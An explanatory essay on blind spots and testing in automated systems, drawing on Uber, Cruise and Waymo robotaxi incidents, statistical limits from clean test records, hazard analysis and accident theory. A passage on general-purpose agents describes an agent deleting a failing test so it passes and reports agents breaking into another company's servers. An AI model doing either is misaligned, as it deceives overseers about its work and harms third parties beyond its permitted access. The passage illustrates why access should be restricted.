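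Screening suits this kind of protection unusually well because all readers examine the same image and answer one narrow question, and the programme already employs a second reader. A doctor assessing a patient with stomach pain has none of these advantages, since there are many possible diagnoses and no colleague routinely repeats the examination. To provide the same protection there, a hospital would have to pay for the second opinion and would probably have to reserve it for patients who could die if a diagnosis were missed.

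## Situations the model was never built to expect

A model can answer with high confidence even when it has no way to represent the case it is given. This is different from two radiologists disagreeing about a mammogram, which can be useful because both know what a cancer looks like. A model's blind spots come from its list of categories, its training data, or rules that hold only in normal conditions.

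### How a blind spot forms

Uber's software had only four labels for everything on the road. A fixed list simplifies the rest of the software because engineers can write rules for each label. But a model that must use a fixed list will assign a label even when none of them fits.

Many classifiers first give each category a score, z, and then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

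pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model can classify objects only as cars, pedestrians or bicycles, and it gives an object scores of 4, 1 and 0 for those categories. The formula that converts scores into probabilities gives a 94 per cent probability that the object is a car. An unfamiliar object with few features of any category might score −6, −9 and −10. The formula would again give 94 per cent for a car, because it uses only the differences between the scores. It discards how low the scores are, which might have shown that the object was unfamiliar.

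An "other" category helps only if the software responds to it sensibly, and Uber's mostly ignored unknown objects.

A situation can also be in the training data but have almost no influence on the model. Training usually reduces the average error over all examples. If ten images in a million show a flooded road, a model that gets all ten wrong can still be right 99.999 per cent of the time. Engineers can give rare examples more weight or create artificial ones, but they must first know which rare examples matter. With only ten images, the model may also learn to recognise something else they have in common, such as a dark sky, instead of the flooding.

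Developers create some blind spots themselves by writing rules into the software that are nearly always right. Uber, for example, assumed that a vehicle keeps to its lane. That assumption failed when the software misclassified a woman pushing a bicycle across the road as a vehicle.

### Was it really unforeseeable?

People often call accidents like these unforeseeable, but that word can describe three quite different situations:

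- People knew about the situation but left it out of the model.
- The situation was in the training data, but too rarely for the model to learn it.
- Nobody had thought of it.

The Tempe crash belongs in the first group, since Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company could also collect such observations because, according to the NTSB, operators could use their tablets to flag events of interest outside the car, such as a stopped school bus. To anticipate this kind of situation, an engineer only needed to know that people cross roads away from crosswalks, even though nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong labels that the software gave Elaine Herzberg.

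The Cruise collision was harder for engineers to anticipate, because another car had thrown a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. A rule that the car must remain stopped after hitting someone would still have protected her from further injury, even if no one had foreseen how she would end up in front of it.

COVID is closer to the third group for an X-ray model built before 2020, although the model's designers knew that new diseases appear and could have planned for an unknown one.

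The remedy depends on the kind of situation. If people already know about a situation, they can add it to the model, keep the system away from it or provide another safeguard. If it is rare, engineers need more examples. If nobody has thought of it, only a general safeguard can help, such as having the system slow down when the input looks unfamiliar.

Hindsight makes the first group look larger than it is. After almost any accident, investigators can find someone who knew it was possible, and no company can model everything its staff have noticed. A fairer test is whether the situation was common or dangerous enough to deserve a decision, as jaywalking on a city street clearly was, and whether anyone made one.

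### Keeping the system where it works

A company can keep a car out of a situation instead of teaching the car to handle it. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. According to the NTSB, the US Department of Transportation introduced the concept in its first policy on automated vehicles, in September 2016.

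In Tempe, Uber limited its test cars to 45 mph and to roads it had mapped in advance. It excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night. The software would not start outside the mapped roads, but the operator was responsible for judging the weather.

The car that killed Herzberg was within all of these limits. They covered the road and the weather but not what people on the road might do, so they gave no protection when someone jaywalked.

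A driverless taxi has no operator to judge the weather, so the company has to judge it remotely or build that judgement into the software. Companies also keep widening the domain in which their taxis operate. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expansion in November 2025 that included San Diego and Sacramento. Each new city has roads and local habits that the existing data may not cover.

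### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be impassable, slowed the car and drove on. Waymo described the event in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and reported that its cars might slow for such water on faster roads without stopping (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

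The car had therefore detected the danger but responded badly. Its software seems to have treated water that might be impassable as something to cross carefully, which is reasonable for a large puddle.

Waymo made its first fix the same day by narrowing the operational design domain. It changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off fast roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May, so the protection still depended on predicting where roads would flood.

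The prediction failed a month after the first incident. During a storm in Atlanta on 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that the flooding began before any flash flood advisory went out. The company also used inputs other than these alerts, but they did not keep the car away either.

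A passenger told the newspaper that her Waymo taxi got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety, and someone at the company had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped there for several minutes. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about what its cars would do if a road flooded because of a burst water main, which a weather forecast can't predict.

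Waymo then suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

By November the cars were failing in a different way. During a storm in San Francisco, a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). It blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Several other Waymo cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, and the company again paused service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

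Stopping is much safer for a passenger than driving into deep water, so this looks like progress. But it happened on city streets, and the recall concerned faster roads, where a car has less time to stop. A stationary car can also block an ambulance.

### Freeway roadworks

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned roadworks, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

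NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better recognition would not solve the second problem, because the software could detect the cones and still steer the car between them to avoid another hazard.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began updating the software on 16 June. The new version was better at recognising roadworks and gave them higher priority. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in roadworks, which is useful because it doesn't depend on a definite identification. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

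The fix did not fully work. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Three cars had entered active roadworks on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were attempting to block Interstate 280. The department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

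Roadworks are foreseeable, since crews plan them and put up signs, but they are hard for self-driving software because the layout differs from one site to the next and can change overnight. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so every car is likely to misread a row of cones in the same way, just as hospitals with the same diagnostic model make the same mistakes.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's cars were designed to follow this rule and often stopped at first, but some then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

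NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), another filing by Waymo, explains how two sensible pieces of software combined to cause this. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way when they were holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past the bus.

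This failure doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups above. Waymo knew about school buses and its cars could recognise them, but the company had missed the interaction between an old feature and a new way of making predictions. Such interactions are hard to check because their number grows much faster than the number of rules. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 possible pairs, and some failures occur only when three or more rules combine.

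Waymo traced its first known case to 22 September 2025 and identified the cause in October. It updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and later recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

The regulator's investigation began in October with a single news report about a bus in Atlanta. Because the fleet had driven 100 million miles by July, officials judged in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* that there had probably been earlier incidents. By late November, the Austin, Texas, school district had documented 19 incidents. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. This restriction would have narrowed the operational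 design domain to protect children while the company tested its fix.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened its review of the fix on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the update. Koopman also concluded, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

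However, at least one later case had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. An empty Waymo taxi stopped for an oncoming bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

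In this case, the car behaved much as a safety engineer would want. It stopped, treated its reading of the scene as uncertain and sent a question to a person, who gave the wrong answer for reasons the NTSB has not yet explained. So the November update may well have removed the original conflict between the two features without removing the hazard, because a car could still pass a bus for another reason.

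Talk1370 reports that investigators added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to their inquiry. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records what it did.

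### When every car needs help at once

Asking a person is a good general response to an unfamiliar situation, but it depends on someone being free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo taxis stalled at junctions. The company said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait for a reply. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

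Such a service can quickly become overloaded, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each question takes 30 seconds, about eight people can answer them all. If a power cut makes each car ask 20 questions an hour, the company needs about 167 people. The company wouldn't notice the problem on an ordinary day, because the questions would come at different times.

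Stopping has a similar weakness. A single stopped taxi is a nuisance, but dozens stopped at junctions where the traffic lights are out can block traffic across a district. Cruise may have made its cars move after collisions to avoid blocking traffic. A fallback also needs testing in the conditions that trigger it, including when the whole fleet uses it at once.

### Safer than human drivers on average

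None of this shows that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in the result, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

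According to the NTSB, the Waymo taxi in the Austin incident was one of six vehicles that passed the stopped school bus. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles, and four of them went by while the taxi was waiting. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do the same.

Robotaxis can have a low crash rate and still have a serious blind spot. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would have 100 serious crashes and robotaxis would have 15, plus five more caused by an uncorrected blind spot. The robotaxis would still have 80 per cent fewer crashes. But the victims of those five crashes might all be roadworkers or schoolchildren, and robotaxis could then be more dangerous than human drivers for these groups while being safer for everyone else.

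Crash rates also leave out most of the incidents described here. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded a total of 25 illegal passes of school buses, which would not count toward a crash rate because none led to a collision. Waymo's comparison covered surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeway roadworks, and it ended before any of these incidents took place.

California's response in November was sensible because the evidence supports different decisions for different conditions. It barred the cars from freeways, where the same failure had recurred after a fix, and let them continue on surface streets, where the safety record is strong.

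### Agents with no fixed domain

A self-driving car can do only a few things, such as steer, brake and accelerate, so most of what surprises its designers comes from the road. A general-purpose AI agent can do far more, and people give it tasks that its developers never planned for. It has no fixed operational design domain (the set of conditions a system is designed to work in), and its developers are often surprised by something the agent itself does.

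Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing test pass. The agent could repair the program, but it could also delete the test. The programmer didn't forbid that because they never imagined the agent would try it. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases of agents taking harmful steps that nobody had asked for, including breaking into another company's servers.

A list of forbidden actions leaves an agent free to do anything its author forgot, and no author can list every harmful action. An agent that chooses among 20 commands at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences, and many of the harmful ones consist of commands that are harmless on their own. An operational design domain for a self-driving car instead lists the permitted conditions and excludes everything else, so if its designers forget a condition, the car stays in the depot.

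Developers can give an agent a rough equivalent of such a domain by limiting what it can reach, for example by letting it work on a copy of one folder, without passwords or an internet connection. This limits the damage without requiring anyone to predict what the agent will do. The protection is weaker when a permitted tool is very general, such as one that runs scripts. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, so its users will be tempted to loosen them.

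Uber's software could not infer that pedestrians jaywalk, but agents built on language models may recognise that an action is harmful even if nobody has listed it, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing. For example, an agent can object to deleting a customer database without having a rule about databases.

But a system can recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it. Waymo's cars detected the floodwater and drove on, and they stopped for school buses but then moved again because of another priority. An agent may likewise recognise that deleting a file is risky and do it anyway, because finishing the task has more influence on its choice. Restricting access also protects against this, since an agent can't delete backups it can't reach.

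## What testing can say about events not yet seen

Nobody can list every situation that a model will get wrong, but a record of past use still lets us estimate an upper limit on how often the unseen ones occur. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg. A short calculation shows that those trips were weak evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

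Suppose an event has the same chance p of happening in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still believable after n clean trials, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n trials without the event would have less than a 5 per cent chance. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a death, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). The rule works for more than about 30 trials.

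Uber's list of earlier crashes includes none in which a test car hit a pedestrian. For 50,000 trips without such a collision, the upper limit is 3/50,000, or about one in 16,700 trips, so the record was compatible with three such collisions in the next 50,000 trips. The route was an 11.2-mile loop, according to the NTSB, so the whole record covers about 560,000 miles. That record could not rule out a fatality rate nearly 500 times that of human drivers.

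Even this limit applies to the car and its operator together. Operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and could brake for them, so a trip without a collision does not show that the software would have avoided anyone on its own.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in general. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 would become 4.74.

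Other questions need even more driving:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

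The figures in the last row give the company an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. They rise steeply as the improvement gets smaller. If the cars were only 5 per cent better than human drivers, the company would need 215 billion miles of driving to show that they caused fewer deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before releasing them. That is still true, but a large commercial fleet can now collect the miles after release, with the public taking part in the test. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. At its pace in the second half of that year, it would have passed 275 million in the summer of 2026. As expected from the table, the evidence comparing Waymo with human drivers is much stronger for injuries than for deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common.

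### Why a mile is not an independent trial

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains why failures tend to cluster. A car meets similar situations one after another, so once it enters conditions its software handles badly, it may stay in them and fail repeatedly. An initial failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. In one cluster of failures, five Waymo cars drove into the same kind of roadworks in Phoenix on a single day.

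Trips without a collision cluster for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that Uber's 50,000 loops came in batches of 50 with nearly identical traffic, light and weather. They would count as about 1,000 independent trips, and the upper limit on the collision rate would be one in 333 trips instead of one in 16,700.

Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence does not always make a claim too optimistic. They also found that a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. A likely reason is that scattered failures, each followed by success, show that the system does not fail in long runs, whereas a system with a clean record may not have reached such a run yet.

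The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers keep updating their cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a possible defence of still treating the failure rate as constant. Separate safety systems that don't rely on machine learning, if the car has them, may keep the overall rate steady while the learned parts change. Uber could not have used this defence, because it had switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

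The Tempe car was running software version 2018.071.3pl, according to the NTSB. The middle number is probably a day of the year, which would make that version only six days old when the car crashed. Most of the 50,000 trips would then have tested earlier software.

### Adding what engineers already know

Evidence from other sources can shorten road testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, and the method uses the worst case for everything else.

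For example, suppose a careful review of the design justifies 90 per cent confidence that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, H. The most pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly a tenth of H if the review is right and just above H if it is wrong. The odds that the car is safer than a human start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death they are:

odds = 9 × exp(0.9 × H × n)

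Reaching 95 per cent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 76 million miles, little more than a quarter of the distance required under the rule of three. But if the review justified only 50 per cent confidence, the car would need 300 million miles. The road test is therefore useful mainly for confirming a strong safety argument, and starting with a weak argument can require a longer test than starting with none.

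### The chance that the next case is new

The rule of three gives a limit for one named event, such as hitting a pedestrian. A developer also needs to know how likely the next case is to be of a kind that nobody has recorded. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate of this while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts:

chance that the next case is new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

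This works because a case that is the only one of its kind in the log would have been a surprise to anyone who had seen only the other cases. The share of such cases in the log is a good guide to how likely the next case is to be of a new kind.

Suppose a company logs 10,000 unusual objects on the road and sorts them into kinds. If 120 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 120/10,000, or 1.2 per cent. If six of those 120 kinds are dangerous, the chance that the next object is of a new and dangerous kind is about 0.06 per cent.

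How fast the chance falls depends on the rare kinds. If there were only 1,000 kinds, all equally common, 10,000 cases would leave almost nothing to discover. Road traffic seems to have a long tail, which means a very large number of kinds that each occur very rarely. In one common mathematical model of a long tail, the number of kinds seen once grows with the square root of the number of cases:

| Cases logged (invented) | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next case is new |
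|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 380 | 0.38% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.12% |

Ten times as much data cuts a car's chance of encountering a new kind of event by only about two-thirds. If the fleet also grows tenfold, it will encounter about three times as many new kinds of event each day, even though each car encounters them less often. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to this combination of rare dangerous events and enormous variety.

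According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), the estimate's percentage error shrinks towards zero with more data for some long-tailed distributions, but not for every distribution. A related formula predicts how many new kinds of event further data will reveal. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that it performs well until the data has doubled but can become unstable after that. A company with a million cases can therefore forecast fairly well how many new kinds will appear in the next million, but its forecast for the next ten million may be unreliable.

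The answer also depends on how people sort the cases. Herzberg's case was not new if they count "pedestrian with a bicycle" as one kind, but it may have been unique if they sort pedestrians by time of day and place of crossing. A new kind does not always cause trouble, since a model may handle an unfamiliar van well. The formula also does not identify situations that the company has seen many times and handles badly, like jaywalking in Tempe.

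### Analysing hazards on paper

Developers can look for blind spots before they appear on the road. In a hazard analysis, engineers start from a description of the system and list ways it could cause harm, with a remedy for each.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through the system's functions and ask how each could fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A deadly failure that scores 10 × 2 × 3 gets the same total as a trivial one that scores 2 × 10 × 3. For a rare situation, the likelihood score is also mostly a guess.

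System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent. Engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed. Engineers applying STPA to Uber's car would quickly have asked how the operator was supposed to know that the software was holding back from braking, since no alarm sounded. STPA is better than FMEA at finding such problems because they can occur when every part works as designed.

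Both methods depend on someone thinking of the danger. The textbook chapter *Safety* warns that no such technique can guarantee a complete list of dangers. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They found that the methods could give this work a useful structure, but would be hard to fit into a fast-paced industry.

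### Simulated and staged scenarios

In a scenario test, engineers put the car in a chosen situation, in simulation or on a track, and record whether it copes. They can build difficult scenarios by combining conditions. One example in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) combines heavy rain, a tight bend, a speed of at least 100 km/h and a vehicle ahead that brakes hard. Nobody can test every combination, because ten conditions with five settings each already give almost 10 million scenarios.

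A program can search for dangerous scenarios. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a learning program that received rewards for producing dangerous encounters between a simulated car and a pedestrian. After 2,000 attempts, a high proportion of its scenarios were failures. It had found walking speeds that put the pedestrian in front of the car at the worst moment, whereas a faster pedestrian crossed safely.

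Such a search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. To estimate that, engineers must multiply the failure rate in the scenario by how often the scenario occurs. Suppose a car fails in 50 of 1,000 simulated runs of a scenario, and engineers estimate that the scenario occurs once in a million miles. That implies five failures per 100 million miles. If the scenario actually occurs ten times as often, the result is too low by a factor of ten, and more simulated runs won't correct it.

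A simulation also contains only the effects that its builders included. Staged tests use real sensors and real brakes, but they are slow and expensive, so engineers can run far fewer of them. They are still the obvious way to test a known danger. Uber had motorised dummies for training its operators to expect jaywalkers, and could have used similar dummies to test how its software handled jaywalkers.

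### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm caused by an inadequate design when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. The Tempe crash illustrates why both are necessary, since the NTSB found that Uber's system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The standard sorts situations into four groups:

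| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers have checked that the car copes | Developers must change the design, restrict the car's use or add a safeguard |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | The car would fail, and nobody knows it |

Developers enter the results of their analyses and tests in the table. They then try to move situations out of the unknown row and shrink the unsafe column until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

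The unknown and unsafe group is the difficult one because nobody can list the cases in it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that the standard requires developers to determine how much rare cases add to the risk, even though developers cannot anticipate all of them. The Good–Turing estimate can give a rough probability of encountering a case from this group if the company has honest records of which new cases were dangerous.

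The grid can also lead a company to overestimate what it knows. A situation belongs in the known row only if the people who can fix it have heard about it.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A detector runs alongside the model and estimates how far each input is from what the model learned. The system treats the input as unfamiliar if the estimate crosses a threshold.

A simple version uses the raw scores that softmax discards. In the earlier example, softmax gave the familiar and unfamiliar objects the same probabilities. But the sum of exp(z) over the categories is about 58 for the familiar object (scores of 4, 1 and 0) and 0.003 for the unfamiliar one (−6, −9 and −10), so a threshold of 1 would separate them. The method fails when an unfamiliar object strongly resembles a known one and so also gets a high score.

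Another approach is to run two different models and look for disagreement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes this with two autopilots in the same car. Comparing the models reveals nothing if both learned from the same incomplete data and make the same mistake.

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar images are rare, as happened with the sepsis model. Suppose 100 images in a million are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct. Uber faced a similar trade-off between false alarms and late responses when it made its software wait a second before emergency braking.

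A correct warning helps only if the response to it is also correct. One Waymo taxi detected floodwater and drove on, and another passed a school bus after asking for help and getting a wrong answer.

It is also hard to measure how good a detector is once it controls the car. If it makes the car brake and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that engineers then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users.

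They also show that logging the number of errors but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For example, four errors in 50,000 decisions might be four needless stops or four missed pedestrians.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Errors that a model makes with low confidence are easier to manage because the system can send those cases to a person, but this doesn't catch confident errors. To find those, a developer can give people access to the model and pay them for every mistake they report, with a larger reward the more confident the model was. Engineers can then study these examples and add them to the training data.

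People are good at finding cases where a model fails because they can use knowledge the model lacks, such as the many odd ways in which someone might cross a road. But they look where they expect it to fail, so their success rate is a poor measure of how often it fails in normal use. Retraining may fix only the examples they found and leave the underlying weakness.

Testing by two independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 30 weaknesses, the other finds 20, and ten are on both lists. The second team found a third of the weaknesses on the first team's list, so it probably found about a third of all the weaknesses, which would make 60 in total. The teams have found 40 between them, so about 20 would remain. If the teams think alike, their lists will overlap more and this estimate will be too low.

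### When detection fails

None of these methods finds everything, so a system also needs a safe fallback, a simple action that limits the harm when the main software can't be trusted. Salako and Muhammad describe a design in which one part of the software proposes what the car should do, a second checks the proposal, and a third takes over with a low-risk manoeuvre if the check fails. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest using detectors of unfamiliar input to trigger a fail-safe.

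A fallback triggered by a detector is useless if the detector misses the problem. Some protection should therefore always be on, such as a lower speed limit, or depend on a different signal. Volvo's emergency brakes were useful because they did not rely on Uber's software to detect its own errors. A rule that the car must stay put after any collision would work the same way.

A mild response can also be enough if it starts early. In Tempe, the software's label for Herzberg changed for the third time 3.8 seconds before impact, which could have served as a warning that the software had not reliably identified her. If the car had then braked gently, at 2 m/s² and within Uber's original limit on jerk, it would have reached her path about three-quarters of a second later than it did, by a rough calculation from the logged speeds. She needed a little under half a second more to get clear. The car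 would also have slowed to about 25 mph. A car that responds this way would slow down for many harmless objects, but that is much easier to accept than frequent hard braking.

Stopping completely is riskier where traffic is fast. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph, but about 104 metres from 65 mph. A robotaxi that stops in a freeway lane just beyond a bend could cause a serious crash. The better fallback there is usually to slow down and leave the lane, if the car can still recognise a safe place to go. Cruise's robotaxi had no safe place to go when it tried to pull over with a woman underneath it.

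A diagnostic model can safely decline to interpret a scan only if a radiologist is available to read it soon. An AI agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. Its developers can prevent this by having the agent build and check the new copy before changing the old one.

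## How the causes combine, and who gets the blame

A self-driving car can have several separate protections, such as a detector of unfamiliar input, a fallback manoeuvre and a person watching the road, so serious accidents usually happen when several fail together. In the Tempe crash, the software mispredicted where a pedestrian was going, Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and the operator was looking down. Safety researchers have three main explanations for why such failures coincide, and each suggests different remedies.

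### Holes that line up

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's protections to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Each slice stops most dangers but has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a danger through. Some holes open suddenly when someone makes a mistake, while others, such as badly designed equipment or too few staff, last for years.

This explains why a badly run organisation can go a long time without an accident, and why the last mistake before an accident may be no worse than many earlier ones. An operator who looked away for six seconds would have harmed nobody on most nights.

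An AI developer who accepts Reason's account should look for the lasting holes in its defences before anything goes wrong, and keep layers of defence that work in different ways. Uber could have left Volvo's automatic braking switched on until its own software worked as well, and its supervisors could have watched the recordings of their operators. Reason did not expect anyone to stop people making mistakes, but he wrote that "we can change the conditions under which humans work".

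Uber's managers caused several of the gaps in its safeguards, and they weakened some safeguards because they were counting on others. The Swiss cheese image is misleading in this respect, because it suggests that the holes in one slice are unrelated to the holes in the next.

### Accidents that more safeguards can't prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody expects (interactive complexity) and in which a failure in one part spreads quickly, leaving little time to intervene (tight coupling). Extra safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

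His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. On 28 March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, so the backup water could not get through. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

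A developer who accepts Perrow's account should make the system simpler and slower instead of adding safety layers. Macrae suggests splitting a diagnostic model into separate stages, having someone approve every change, and installing "circuit breakers" that halt a spreading failure. He cites the American stock market crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Perrow's argument implies that developers should not deploy a dangerous system they can't simplify or slow down.

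Waymo's school-bus fault fits this account well, because two reasonable features combined to produce behaviour nobody intended. Uber's crash in Tempe fits less well, because Uber knew that people jaywalk and an attentive operator would have had time to brake.

The claim that accidents are inevitable also gives no estimate of how often they will happen. Airliners are complex and highly automated, yet Elish notes that automation has made flying significantly safer over the past few decades. Even Three Mile Island involved ordinary neglect. The pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

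### Loss of control

For Nancy Leveson, accidents happen when nobody keeps a system within safe limits, which can occur even if every part works. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies her work to AI. In her account, a person or program that controls something needs four things:

- a goal, including limits that it must never cross
- the means to act
- feedback about what is happening
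- a reasonably accurate model of how the thing it controls behaves

Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches reality. The controller then does something unsafe, fails to act, acts at the wrong moment, or stops too soon or too late.

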